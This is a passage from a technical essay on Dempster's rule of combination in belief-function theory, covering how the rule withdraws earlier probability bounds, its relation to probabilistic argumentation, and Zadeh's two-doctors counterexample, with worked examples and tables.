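Cattaneo also proves the converse. If we allow every form of dependence between the sources, the smallest possible conflict is the largest value of Bel₁(E) − Pl₂(E) over all hypotheses E. For the two witnesses this is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, the lowest possible probability that both are reliable. When Bel₁(E) never exceeds Pl₂(E), some form of dependence removes the conflict, and combining the sources under that dependence preserves every bound. Any bound that Dempster's rule withdraws in such cases is withdrawn because the rule assumes independence.

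Suppose two reports each give a probability of 0.6 to a and 0.4 to b. Keeping this distribution would preserve every bound in both reports. Dempster's rule instead multiplies the probabilities and rescales them, which raises a to 0.36/0.52 = 0.692 and lowers b to 0.308. Cattaneo considers such a change unnecessary nonmonotonicity when the sources' independence is doubtful, and proposes a rule for those cases that minimizes conflict.

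If the sources really are independent, however, the change can be correct. Tammet and colleagues consider two sources that start from a prior probability of 1/2 and base their reports on separate evidence, which is independent given the true answer. If each reports a well-calibrated probability of 0.8 that a claim is true, the correct combined probability is 0.94. Multiplying and rescaling gives the same number. The probability that the claim is false falls from 0.2 to 0.06, so the combination is nonmonotonic by Yager's definition. Any change to an exact probability is nonmonotonic in this sense, because its interval is a single point. A rule that always preserved such bounds would have to leave the probability at 0.8 even when the second source agreed with the first.

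### Shifted, displaced and wider intervals

Yager links monotonicity to a shrinking gap between belief and plausibility, but a narrower interval can still violate an earlier bound. After the first witness, the interval for a is [0.8, 1], with a width of 0.2. After both witnesses, it is [0.667, 0.833], with a width of 0.167, and most of it lies below the old lower bound of 0.8. Someone who measured knowledge by width alone would count this as a gain and miss that the lower bound had been withdrawn.

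The second witness alone gives b the interval [0.5, 1], but both witnesses together give [0.167, 0.333], which lies entirely outside it. On Dempster and Yager's reading, these are contradictory statements about the probability of b.

The interval can also become wider. Take a report on the frame {a, b, c} with

m₁({a}) = 0.9, m₁({b, c}) = 0.1,

and combine it with certainty that the answer is b or c. The conflict is 0.9, and the only surviving mass, 0.1 on {b, c}, becomes 1 after rescaling. The interval for b widens from [0, 0.1] to [0, 1]. The first report limited the plausibility of b only by supporting a, and it contained no information about how to choose between b and c. Now that a is impossible, nothing limits the plausibility of b.

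A slightly unreliable second report has a similar effect. If it puts 0.9 on {b, c} and 0.1 on the whole frame, the conflict is 0.81 and the plausibility of b rises from 0.1 to 0.1/0.19 ≈ 0.526.

We can derive a limit on this widening. The width of the interval for E is the total mass of the focal sets that overlap both E and not-E. If B ∩ C overlaps both, then B must overlap both as well. Before rescaling, the combined mass on such sets therefore cannot exceed the width that the first report gave, and so

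Pl₁₂(E) − Bel₁₂(E) ≤ (Pl₁(E) − Bel₁(E)) / (1 − K).

The width can grow by at most a factor of 1/(1 − K), so it cannot grow without conflict (K = 0). In the example with certainty, this factor is 10, and the width grows from 0.1 to 1. If the first report gives an exact probability for E, the width stays at 0, so the combination also gives an exact probability, though often a different one.

The same limit applies to the second report, but the combined interval can still be wider than both original intervals. On the frame {a, b, c, d}, suppose one report assigns mass 0.5 to {a} and 0.5 to {b, c}, and the other assigns 0.5 to {d} and 0.5 to {b, c}. Each report gives b the interval [0, 0.5]. The two reports' focal sets overlap only where both are {b, c}, so the combination puts all its mass on {b, c} and the interval for b becomes [0, 1].

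Each of these examples concerns the effect of one particular report. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, study changes that occur whatever the reasoner learns. In dilation, every possible answer to another question widens the interval for a hypothesis, and the new interval contains the old one. In sure loss, the new interval lies entirely above the old one for every answer, or entirely below it for every answer. The example with certainty in {b, c} is not dilation, because learning the opposite, that the answer is a, would have narrowed the interval for b to [0, 0]. Similarly, the example in which the interval for b moved down is not sure loss, because the interval would have become [0.9, 1] if the first witness had also named b.

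Dempster's rule can nevertheless produce dilation. Gong and Meng imagine a poll before the 2016 US election that asks people whether they will vote for Clinton or Trump and whether they identify as Democrats or Republicans. Forty percent of respondents answer both questions and are split equally among the four combinations. Another 20% give only their vote, 20% give only their party, and 20% answer neither question. Those who answer only one question are split equally between its two options. The mass supporting a vote for Clinton is 0.3, and the mass compatible with one is 0.7.

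Suppose we learn that a voter is a Democrat. The mass on Republicans, 0.3, conflicts with this. Clinton's supporters lose a third of their mass (0.1 of 0.3), while the whole poll loses 30%. No other group becomes committed to Clinton, so L − G = 0.1, just above K · Bel₁(E) = 0.09. Belief that the voter supports Clinton falls to 0.286, and the plausibility of that support rises to 0.714. Since the poll is symmetric, learning that the voter is a Republican gives the same interval.

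## Comparison with logical entailment from unreliable premises

When reports are certain and consistent, Dempster's rule works like logical entailment. If one report puts all its mass on a set A and another puts all its mass on B, the combination puts mass 1 on A ∩ B. A hypothesis then has belief 1 exactly when "the answer is in A" and "the answer is in B" together entail it. Further certain reports cannot lower that belief if they are consistent with the first two.

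The match ends when the intersection is empty. The premises then entail everything, whereas Dempster's rule gives no result, because K = 1.

To extend the comparison to uncertain reports, we need to know whether the first witness's 0.8 is the probability that the witness is reliable or a lower limit on the probability that the statement is true. Dempster's rule fits the reliability reading, and most of the comparison with logic depends on that reading.

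### Probabilistic argumentation

The 1993 paper *Probabilistic Assumption-Based Reasoning* (Kohlas and Monney, 2013) develops a theory of inference from uncertain assumptions, now known as probabilistic argumentation. The reasoner accepts a set of ordinary logical sentences, some of which mention assumptions. Each assumption is a proposition with a known probability of being true, independent of the others. A scenario assigns true or false to every assumption. The reasoner uses classical logic within each scenario, and probabilities apply only to the scenarios.

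Their example is a burglar alarm that sounds only if there is a burglar or some other cause, such as an earthquake. There is a 1% chance that another cause is present. When the alarm sounds, the premises entail a burglary in every scenario without another cause. These scenarios have a total probability of 0.99, so Kohlas and Monney give the burglary a degree of support of 0.99. This is the probability that the premises prove a burglary. The probability that one took place may be higher, since a burglar could have come during an earthquake. Judea Pearl (1999), in *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions*, likewise identifies belief functions with probabilities of provability.

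Suppose the owner then establishes for certain that nobody broke in. The scenarios without another cause now contradict the evidence. Since a contradiction entails everything, they still entail a burglary. Kohlas and Monney use the term quasi-support for the total probability of the scenarios in which the premises entail a hypothesis, including the contradictory ones. The quasi-support for a burglary is still 0.99. But a contradictory scenario can't be the actual one, so to calculate support they exclude these scenarios and rescale the probabilities of the others:

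support(H) = (quasi-support(H) − k) / (1 − k),

where k is the total probability of the contradictory scenarios. Here k is 0.99, so support for a burglary drops to 0.

Haenni, Romeijn and colleagues, in *Possible Semantics for a Common Framework of Probabilistic Logics*, apply this model to unreliable sources. For each source, they introduce the assumption that it is reliable and accept the premise that if it is reliable, its statement is true. In the two-witness example, the premises are "if the first witness is reliable, the answer is a" and "if the second witness is reliable, the answer is b". Both premises are certain, but the witnesses are reliable only with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, respectively.

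### The four scenarios

| Scenario | Probability | What the premises entail about the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both witnesses reliable | 0.4 | a and b, and therefore everything |
| Only the first reliable | 0.4 | a |
| Only the second reliable | 0.1 | b |
| Neither reliable | 0.1 | nothing |

Before the second witness testified, the premises entailed a in scenarios with a total probability of 0.8. The second witness's testimony splits the case in which the first witness is reliable into two scenarios with probability 0.4 each. a follows in both, although b also follows in one of them, so the quasi-support for a stays at 0.8.

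The same argument works for any new premise. The new premise may split an old scenario into several parts, but the premises that held in the old scenario still hold in each part. Because entailment is monotonic, each part entails everything the old scenario did. The probabilities of the parts add up to that of the old scenario, so quasi-support cannot fall.

Support can fall. The contradictory scenario has probability 0.4, so

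support(a) = (0.8 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.667.

For b, the belief is (0.5 − 0.4)/0.6 = 0.167. Dempster's rule gives these same beliefs, because k is the conflict K and each consistent scenario contributes its probability to the set of answers compatible with it.

*Embedding Default Logic in Propositional Argumentation Systems* contrasts argumentation systems with other nonmonotonic formalisms on this point, because all of their inference is classical. No scenario ever loses a conclusion. The nonmonotonicity comes entirely from conditioning on consistency, which changes the probabilities of the scenarios. We can see this by rewriting the formula for support as

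support(H) = 1 − (1 − quasi-support(H)) / (1 − k).

The numerator, 1 − quasi-support(H), is the probability of the scenarios that do not entail H, and the denominator is the probability of the consistent scenarios. A new premise can lower either probability but can't raise it. Support falls when the denominator shrinks by a larger factor than the numerator. For a, the scenarios that do not entail it have probability 0.2 both before and after the second witness, while the probability of the consistent scenarios falls from 1 to 0.6, so the share of consistent scenarios that do not entail a rises from 0.2 to 0.333.

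*Probabilistic Logic and Probabilistic Networks* (Haenni, 2007) counts this nonmonotonic response to new evidence as a requirement for degrees of belief. *Towards a Unifying Theory of Logical and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Haenni, 2005) presents logic and probability as the two extremes of probabilistic argumentation. If no proposition has a probability, there is only one scenario, and support is 1 for whatever consistent premises entail and 0 for everything else. If every proposition has a probability, each scenario determines the answer to every question, and support is an ordinary conditional probability, which new evidence can raise or lower. The two witnesses fall between these extremes because a scenario determines who is reliable but may not determine the answer.

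The model so far treats an unreliable witness as uninformative. Haenni and colleagues also consider dishonest sources, whose statements are always false. If both witnesses are of this kind, then in the scenario where neither is reliable, the answer is neither a nor b, so it must be c. Excluding the contradictory scenario then gives exact probabilities of 0.667 for a and 0.167 each for b and c. The plausibility of a is now 0.667 instead of 0.833, but belief in a still falls from 0.8 to 0.667.

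### Crossed bounds without normalization

A reasoner who wants to keep every earlier bound could leave out the conditioning step, using quasi-support for H as the lower bound and 1 minus the quasi-support for not-H as the upper bound. This upper bound equals the plausibility from unnormalized combination. Quasi-support never falls when a report is added, so the lower bound never falls and the upper bound never rises, and the reasoner never has to withdraw either one.

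The two-witness example shows the cost:

| Hypothesis | Lower bound without normalization | Upper bound without normalization | Interval from Dempster's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {a} | 0.8 | 0.5 | [0.667, 0.833] |
| {b} | 0.5 | 0.2 | [0.167, 0.333] |
| {c} | 0.4 | 0.1 | [0, 0.167] |
| {a, b} | 0.9 | 0.6 | [0.833, 1] |

Every lower bound is above the corresponding upper bound. For example, the probability of *a* cannot be both at least 0.8 and at most 0.5, so its bounds contradict each other as two incompatible premises do.

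The row for c shows a lower bound of 0.4, even though neither witness named c. This bound comes entirely from the scenario in which both witnesses are reliable, which entails c only because it is contradictory and so entails everything. Even the proposition that the answer is outside the frame has a quasi-support of 0.4. Under unnormalized combination, every hypothesis gets a quasi-support of at least K, a numerical counterpart of the logical principle that everything follows from a contradiction.

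More reports make this worse. Suppose five witnesses with reliability 0.8 name a, and five with reliability 0.5 name b. The probability that each side includes at least one reliable witness is (1 − 0.2⁵)(1 − 0.5⁵) = 0.968, so the quasi-support for c is 0.968. Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0 in c and 0.990 in a.

The lower bound for H is K plus the mass on nonempty sets inside H. The upper bound is the mass on those same sets plus the mass on sets that overlap both H and not-H. The bounds therefore cross exactly when K is greater than the mass on the overlapping sets. With the original witnesses, K is 0.4 and the overlapping mass is 0.1, so the bounds cross. If the second witness were only 10% reliable, K would be 0.08 and the overlapping mass for a would be 0.18, giving a bounds of 0.8 and 0.9. But c would still have a lower bound of 0.08 that rested on an impossible scenario.

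Counting only the nonempty focal sets, as the definition of belief requires, would avoid this, but belief in a would then be 0.4 before normalization, which is further below the original 0.8 than the normalized result is. Skipping normalization preserves the lower bounds only if the contradictory scenario counts as support for everything.

Another option is to report the conflict separately. *Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search* (Tammet, 2026) describes an automated theorem prover that lists positive support, negative support, conflict and ignorance as four separate figures, calculated by its own methods. A similar list for *a*, based on the unnormalized masses, would show 0.4 for, 0.1 against, 0.4 in conflict and 0.1 undecided. This shows the disagreement but leaves open how far to trust the first witness now.

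### Reports as constraints on a probability

The 0.8 might instead be a constraint on the probability of a. Haenni and colleagues call this the standard semantics for premises with probabilities. Each premise restricts the set of probability distributions, and the conclusion is the range of probabilities that a hypothesis can have in the distributions satisfying every premise.

In one example, "a or not b" has probability 1, and "a and b" has a probability of at most 0.25. The first premise means a is true whenever b is, so b has the same probability as "a and b", which lies in [0, 0.25]. The probability of a could be anything from 0 to 1. If we learn that "a and b" has a probability of exactly 0.25, the interval for a narrows to [0.25, 1] and the interval for b narrows to the single value 0.25.

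This kind of inference is monotonic because a further constraint can only remove distributions, just as a further premise in logical entailment can only remove possible worlds. The two witnesses' reports give the constraints P(a) ≥ 0.8 and P(b) ≥ 0.5, but a and b exclude each other, so their probabilities can't add up to 1.3. No distribution satisfies both constraints, so every bound follows trivially, just as every conclusion follows from inconsistent premises. Haenni calls such premises over-determined and takes the empty set of distributions as a sign that "something is wrong".

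The two readings also differ when the constraints are compatible. If the second witness is only 10% reliable, the constraints P(a) ≥ 0.8 and P(b) ≥ 0.1 put the probability of a in [0.8, 0.9]. Dempster's rule gives [0.783, 0.978], which extends past both ends of that interval. If two witnesses with 80% reliability both name a, the constraint reading, which keeps every bound, imposes the same constraint twice and leaves the lower bound at 0.8. On the reliability reading, the lower bound rises to 0.96, the probability that at least one of them is reliable.

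The constraint reading is right for some reports. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions (2015)* rejects Dempster's rule because of an example in which two sources agree about a coin's bias and the rule gives a much stronger bias than either source reported. According to the paper, the rule treats reports about a single phenomenon as if they concerned independent ones. This is right for the coin. If both sources report a 0.6 chance of heads on the next toss, both numbers refer to the same toss, and multiplying them treats it as two. But the objection does not apply to the witnesses. Although they speak about the same answer, the rule multiplies the probabilities that they are reliable, and one witness's reliability is a separate matter from the other's.

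### Contradiction as evidence about reliability

The reliability reading offers a simple argument for normalizing. Because the witnesses contradict each other, at least one of them is unreliable. Before we compared their statements, the probability that both were reliable was 0.4. Excluding that case lowers the first witness's reliability from 0.8 to 0.4/0.6 = 0.667. The only evidence for a is that this witness named a, so support for a must also fall to 0.667. Keeping it at 0.8 would ignore the new evidence against the witness's reliability.

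Entailment does not determine which of two contradictory premises to drop, but here the earlier reliabilities determine how much trust each witness loses.

Wilson (2013), in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, a 1993 paper, objects that the argument assumes independence and then conditions on information that destroys it. Anyone who knows what both witnesses said already knows that they can't both be reliable, and so shouldn't treat their reliabilities as independent. Whether this matters depends on when the reasoner assessed the reliabilities. Suppose they are 0.4 and 0.5. If these figures already take the contradiction into account, the probability is 0.4 that only the first witness is reliable, 0.5 that only the second is, and 0.1 that neither is, so belief in a should stay at 0.4. Dempster's rule would count the contradiction a second time by multiplying and rescaling, which lowers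 belief in a to 0.25. With 0.8 and 0.5 this mistake can't arise, because two reliabilities that already reflect the contradiction can't add up to more than 1.

Shafer's comparison with randomly coded messages answers the objection if the reliabilities come from evidence such as the witnesses' past records, rather than from comparing what they said this time. Wilson accepts this answer but considers it limited. For many belief functions, the probabilities had no meaning before the messages arrived, and it is often hard to judge whether a piece of evidence resembles a random code.

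Wilson offers a different justification, which does not begin by assuming independence. It requires that contradictory scenarios and scenarios already known to be impossible get probability 0, and it adds two assumptions:

- Excluding one of a source's cases has the same effect before combination as after it.
- Certain reports that do not conflict with an uncertain one leave its probabilities unchanged.

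Wilson proves that Dempster's rule is the only rule that satisfies all of these conditions. The two-witness example shows how they determine the result. If we learn that the second witness is unreliable and exclude the reliable case before combining, the second report gives no information, so the first witness is still reliable with probability 0.8 and unreliable with probability 0.2. By the first assumption, the scenarios "only the first reliable" and "neither reliable" must have the same ratio, 4 : 1, after combination. If we learn instead that the first witness is unreliable, the same reasoning gives a ratio of 1 : 1 between "only the second reliable" and "neither reliable". The contradictory scenario has probability 0, so "only the first reliable" must have probability 0.667 and the other two scenarios 0.167 each.

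For witnesses, the assumptions mean that if we learned the second was unreliable, our trust in the first should return to 0.8. This is reasonable for two strangers, but not for Betty and Sally, who might both have mistaken a dog for a burglar. Discovering Sally's mistake would make it more likely that Betty made the same one. Wilson concedes that the first assumption is strong and that it is unclear when it should hold.

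### Testing the reliability argument

Besides knowing that at least one witness is unreliable, we know which answers they gave, and these could be more probable in some scenarios than in others. Suppose that the three answers are equally probable beforehand and that an unreliable witness names one at random. If only the first witness is reliable, the probability of hearing "a" from the first and "b" from the second is 1/9, because the true answer must be a and the second witness must name b by chance. The probability is the same if only the second is reliable or if neither is. The answers therefore do not change the relative probabilities of the three consistent scenarios, and a full Bayesian calculation also gives a probability of 0.667 that the first witness is reliable.

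Under Dempster's rule, contradiction can lower a witness's reliability, but agreement cannot raise it. Suppose two witnesses, each 80% reliable, both name a. The probability that they do so is 1/3 if both are reliable and 1/9 if one or both are unreliable. The Bayesian calculation therefore raises each witness's reliability from 0.8 to 0.912, and the probability that at least one is reliable becomes 0.982. Dempster's rule leaves the reliabilities at 0.8 and assigns a belief of 0.96 to a, because K is 0 and conditioning rules out no combination of reliable and unreliable witnesses. Raising the reliabilities would require prior probabilities for the answers and for what unreliable witnesses say, which mass functions do not provide.

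Tammet and colleagues interpret normalization as repeated draws, which they simulated. In their example with support of 0.8 and opposition of 0.3, the simulated frequencies were within 0.1 percentage points of the values given by Dempster's rule.

They also describe a situation in which discarding draws would be a mistake. One search looks for passages that support a claim, and an independent search looks for passages that contradict it. If they succeed with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both succeed 40% of the time, which is possible because one text can support a claim that another disputes. The probability of finding support and no opposition is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the same as the unnormalized mass on {a}. Whether to normalize therefore depends on whether 0.8 is the probability that a witness is reliable, in which case the witness's statement must be true, or the probability that a search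 finds a supporting passage, even though the passage may be wrong.

A betting simulation shows how the choice can affect a bettor's wealth. In each round, the bettor divides all their wealth between the two outcomes in proportion to a forecast, at even odds. In the model with discarded draws, forecasts based on Dempster's rule, with the uncommitted mass split evenly, increased wealth by an average of 0.227 bits per round, where one bit is a doubling. Forecasts based on the unnormalized product lost 0.068 bits per round. The simulation assumes that opposed sources are never both decisive, so it measures the loss from ignoring that assumption where it holds, but not how often it holds.

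The argument also assumes that the frame contains the true answer. Adding a fourth answer d, meaning "none of the others", doesn't change the conflict between witnesses who name a and b, because {a} and {b} are still disjoint and K is still 0.4. But it can remove the conflict between reports that rule answers out. Suppose one report rules out b and c with probability 0.8, and another rules out a with probability 0.5. On the frame {a, b, c}, they support {a} and {b, c}, K is 0.4, and belief in a falls from 0.8 to 0.667. With d on the frame, they support {a, d} and {b, c, d}, which overlap because both reports can be right if the answer is d. The product of 0.4 goes to {d}, K is 0, and belief in {a, d} stays at 0.8. Normalizing on the smaller frame would treat evidence for a missing answer as evidence that one of the sources was unreliable.

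Wilson recommends adding such an answer whenever the list may be incomplete, which makes the frame exhaustive again. If we later learned that d was false, excluding it would bring belief in a to 0.667, the same as on the smaller frame. Smets justified normalization in the same way, by combining as if the frame might be incomplete and then conditioning on its being complete. Wilson rejects this justification because someone who knows the frame is complete should use that knowledge from the beginning.

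## Zadeh's counterexample: two doctors and a brain tumour

Lotfi Zadeh, the computer scientist best known for fuzzy sets, raised the most famous objection to Dempster's rule in a 1979 memo and repeated it in a 1984 review of Shafer's book. In his example, which the R Project's *Zadeh Example* restates, two doctors examine a patient. The first assigns a probability of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The second assigns 0.99 to concussion and also 0.01 to a brain tumour.

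The frame consists of the three diagnoses, which are mutually exclusive. The doctors agree only when both name a tumour, and the product of their masses for that diagnosis is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other three products belong to incompatible pairs, so the conflict is K = 0.9801 + 0.0099 + 0.0099 = 0.9999. Dempster's rule divides the remaining 0.0001 by 1 − K, which is also 0.0001, so belief in a tumour becomes 1.

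Every focal set has a single member, so belief and plausibility are equal and one number describes each interval:

| Hypothesis | First doctor | Second doctor | Both doctors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meningitis | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Concussion | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Tumour | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Meningitis or tumour | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Concussion or tumour | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

### Zadeh's case against normalization

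The objection has four steps:

1. Both doctors consider a tumour very unlikely.
2. If every report considers a hypothesis very unlikely, the combination should too.
3. Dempster's rule makes the tumour certain.
4. Before normalization the tumour had a mass of only 0.0001, so normalization is at fault.

The doctors' exact figures make no difference. In *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, Dezert, Tchamova and Han replace 0.99 and 0.01 with 0.9 and 0.1, and belief in a tumour is still 1. They find this insensitivity even more questionable than the result itself.

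Zadeh's deeper objection is that normalization hides part of what the experts think. In his example, a defence minister asks experts where a submarine is, and some reply that there is no submarine. Suppose two of ten experts place it in a certain bay, one places it elsewhere and seven deny that it exists. Leaving out the seven raises support for the bay from 20% to 67%. This would mislead the minister only because the frame omits a possible answer, "there is no submarine". In the doctors' case, by contrast, the conflicting mass belongs to a patient having two mutually exclusive illnesses, which is impossible by assumption.

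One could drop that assumption, since a patient might have both meningitis and a concussion. Both doctors could then be right, K would be 0, and belief in meningitis would stay at 0.99. Belief in a tumour would be 0.0199, the probability that at least one doctor's report points to it. So the example depends on both the doctors' numbers and the assumption that the illnesses exclude each other.

Zadeh (1986), in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, recasts the theory in terms of database tables. Each row stands for an individual and holds a set of values that the individual might have. Belief in a hypothesis is the share of rows whose set guarantees it. Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, a paper from 1986, represent two sources as two columns of one table. They allow the sources to be combined only if some table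 reproduces both reports and has overlapping sets in every row.

The doctors fail this test. The first column would have to contain {meningitis} in 99% of the rows, and nothing in the second column overlaps it. Any two different probability distributions fail, because single answers overlap only when they are identical. Zadeh and Ralescu give the example of one source that puts 2/3 on a set and 1/3 on a disjoint set, and another that reverses the figures. Dempster's rule gives each set 1/2, which is not a strange result, but their criterion rules out the combination.

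A table of this kind exists exactly when some form of dependence between the sources would remove the conflict. By Cattaneo's result, that means Bel₁(E) never exceeds Pl₂(E). The criterion therefore excludes reports whose bounds no belief function could preserve, but Dempster's rule can still be nonmonotonic for the reports it admits. For example, the witness with 80% reliability who names a and a witness with 10% reliability who names b meet the criterion, yet the rule lowers belief in a from 0.8 to 0.783.

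*Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Yen, 2013), a reply from 1987, builds a different model in which the masses are conditional distributions, and finds that Zadeh's restriction does not affect the rule in that model. Conditioning matters because two columns that describe the same patients cannot contain 99% meningitis and 99% concussion. But 99% of patients with one test result could have meningitis while 99% of patients with another have a concussion, and a patient with both results would then be unusual but possible.

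### Exclusions that entail a tumour

The second doctor's report lowers belief in meningitis from 0.99 to 0 and raises the plausibility of a tumour from 0.01 to 1. These withdrawals are nearly as large as possible. But the first doctor was also certain that the patient had meningitis or a tumour, and the second was certain of a concussion or a tumour. Dempster's rule always keeps beliefs of 1 at 1, and only a tumour is consistent with both certainties, so the combined belief in a tumour must be 1.

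Suppose the first doctor had reported only a mass of 1 on {meningitis, tumour}, and the second only a mass of 1 on {concussion, tumour}. These sets overlap, so K is 0 and no normalization is needed. All the mass goes to {tumour}, and the tumour's interval narrows from [0, 1] to [1, 1] without any bound being withdrawn. This inference is monotonic, yet it gives the same result that Zadeh blames on normalization.

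The second step of Zadeh's argument is also false as a general principle. Suppose someone has left a key in the car, the office or the kitchen. Anna has searched the office and ruled it out, and she thinks the key is almost certainly in the car. Ben has searched the car and ruled it out, and he thinks the key is almost certainly in the office. Both consider the kitchen very unlikely, but if they searched properly, the key is there. It no longer matters how unlikely they thought the kitchen was. For the same reason, changing the doctors' 0.99 to 0.9 has no effect.

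Each doctor gives the tumour a small probability and rules out only the diagnosis that the other favours. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination*, which generalizes Zadeh's example, therefore misdescribes the reports when it explains the result by saying that both doctors agree the patient does not have a tumour.

Any other rule would also have to withdraw at least one of the doctors' bounds. The first doctor's belief in meningitis is 0.99 and the second doctor's plausibility for it is 0, so no belief function can satisfy both reports. If a rule keeps both doctors' exclusions, belief in a tumour must rise to 1, so a rule that keeps the tumour at 0.01 must give up at least one exclusion. Averaging the two reports, for example, gives meningitis a belief of 0.495, although the second doctor had ruled it out.

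### Whether the zeros are meant literally

According to R Project, Haenni replied to Zadeh in 2005 that the surprising result came from the way Zadeh modelled the situation and not from a failure of the rule. The R Project example develops this idea. It treats a zero as a sign that the doctor never considered the other diagnosis, so the doctors were working with different lists of illnesses. It then combines them on the assumption that the patient's illness is one that at least one of them names. Each product goes to the union of the two diagnoses instead of their intersection:

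- 0.9801 on {meningitis, concussion}
- 0.0099 on {meningitis, tumour}
- 0.0099 on {concussion, tumour}
- 0.0001 on {tumour}.

Meningitis and concussion each have a plausibility of 0.99 and the tumour only 0.0199, which matches most people's reaction to the example. But belief in meningitis is 0, as it was under Dempster's rule, so the first doctor's lower bound of 0.99 is still lost. The assumption also lowers belief when sources agree. If two witnesses who are each 80% reliable both name a, taking unions gives a belief of 0.64 in a, less than the 0.8 from either witness alone.

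*DSmT*, a paper that proposes a rival theory of combination, objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original one open. The inputs do differ, but the original leaves only two possibilities. If each doctor really has ruled out the other's diagnosis, the patient has a tumour. If not, the zeros misstate their opinions, and the calculation should start from other numbers.

A small change to the second doctor's figures is enough to change the result. Suppose the second doctor gives concussion 0.98, the tumour 0.01 and meningitis 0.01. The surviving products are 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for meningitis and 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 for the tumour. K is 0.99, and after rescaling, meningitis has a belief of 0.99 and the tumour 0.01, the same figures the first doctor gave. The first doctor still excludes concussion, so the second doctor's 0.98 is discarded, and the equal values the second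 doctor gives the other two diagnoses favour neither.

Dezert and colleagues consider a similar example more telling than Zadeh's. In it, the second doctor's report seems to have no effect. For example, the first doctor might put 0.6 on {meningitis} and 0.4 on {meningitis, tumour}, while the second puts 0.8 on {concussion}, 0.1 on {meningitis, tumour} and 0.1 on the frame. The conflict K is 0.8, yet Dempster's rule returns the first doctor's report unchanged. Dezert and colleagues show that this happens for every choice of the numbers, whether the conflict is high or low, and call it abnormal because the second report is informative.

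The cause is again an exclusion. The first doctor is certain that it isn't concussion, and the second report is informative only about concussion. If the first doctor has a 10% chance of being unreliable, so that 0.1 of the mass moves to the whole frame, the second report lowers belief in meningitis from 0.54 to 0.386 and raises belief in concussion to 0.286.

Zadeh's doctors can also soften their exclusions symmetrically. In the following table, each doctor gives the tumour 0.01, gives a small probability to the other's diagnosis and gives the rest to their own:

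| Probability given to the other's diagnosis | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.835 |
| 0.0001 | 0.332 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| 0.001 | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.048 |
| 0.01 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.005 |

The tumour is the leading diagnosis only if each doctor considers the other's diagnosis at least roughly a hundred times less likely than a tumour. People who find the verdict absurd probably don't believe that the doctors' zeros are this exact. That is a reasonable doubt about the inputs. It also points to a practical problem, because people often write 0 when they mean "negligible", and Dempster's rule treats the 0 as exact.

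### Discounting the reports

Unlike the witnesses in earlier examples, who left some mass on the frame in case they were unreliable, Zadeh's doctors leave none, which treats them as fully reliable. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap--Dunn logic* (2022) attributes the odd result in a case of two disagreeing doctors to this assumption, and describes discounting the reports before combining them. Daniel lists the reliability of sources, their independence and the conflicts between them among the frequently misunderstood aspects of combining belief functions.

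Suppose each doctor has a 10% chance of being unreliable. Discounting multiplies the original masses by 0.9 and puts the remaining 0.1 on the frame. The first doctor's masses become 0.891 on meningitis, 0.009 on the tumour and 0.1 on the frame, and the second doctor's change in the same way. K is about 0.81, and the intervals are:

| Diagnosis | First doctor | Second doctor | Both doctors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
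| Meningitis | [0.891, 0.991] | [0, 0.1] | [0.469, 0.521] |
| Concussion | [0, 0.1] | [0.891, 0.991] | [0.469, 0.521] |
| Tumour | [0.009, 0.109] | [0.009, 0.109] | [0.010, 0.063] |

Discounting removes the result that made Zadeh's example famous, the certainty that the patient has a tumour. The combination is monotonic for the tumour, because the new interval lies inside the earlier ones. It is still nonmonotonic for meningitis, where belief falls from 0.891 to 0.469 and plausibility rises from the second doctor's 0.1 to 0.521.

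The strange verdict and the withdrawn bounds can therefore occur separately. If the doctors report only their exclusions, Dempster's rule still gives the verdict of a tumour, but no bound is withdrawn. Bounds are withdrawn without a strange verdict when the doctors allow for their own mistakes, or when sources are in much milder conflict. In the earlier example with support of 0.8 and opposition of 0.3, the conflict K is only 0.24, and belief in the claim drops from 0.8 to 0.74. The tumour verdict is not in itself a reason to object to that drop.

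*Infinite classes of counter-examples* strongly rejects the idea that discounting beforehand can solve every problem with the rule. A reasoner who chooses the discount rate after seeing an unwelcome answer is just adjusting the inputs to get a better one. The rate should come from something like the doctors' records of past diagnoses. But the exact rate matters little in Zadeh's case. Assuming a 1% chance that each doctor is unreliable already reduces belief in a tumour to 0.015 and gives meningitis and concussion 0.490 each.

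### The same verdict from ordinary probability

Zadeh and Ralescu consider normalization especially doubtful when the reports are probability distributions. But multiplying and rescaling probabilities can be correct, as in the yes-or-no example from Tammet and colleagues, where two calibrated reports shared a prior of 1/2 and rested on independent evidence. The same reasoning applies to three diagnoses that are equally probable beforehand. If the shared prior makes some answers more probable than others, multiplying the reports counts it twice, so the calculation has to divide by it once.

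The conclusion in Zadeh's example follows from even weaker assumptions. If the first doctor's evidence reduces the probability of concussion to 0, conditioning on the second doctor's evidence cannot raise it again. Likewise, if the second doctor's evidence reduces the probability of meningitis to 0, the first doctor's evidence cannot raise it. A Bayesian who accepts both zeros must conclude that the patient has a tumour, whatever the prior probabilities and however the doctors' evidence is related.

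This answers the objection that only belief functions give this verdict. It also shows how strange the doctors' reports are. Suppose the three illnesses are equally common and the doctors' findings are independent given the illness. The first doctor's finding favours meningitis over a tumour by 99 to 1, so it can occur in at most one in 99 tumour patients. The same limit applies to the second doctor's finding, so both can occur together in at most one in 9,801 tumour patients, and in no one else. If a hospital saw such pairs of reports more often, it would have good evidence that its doctors were wrong to assign zeros.

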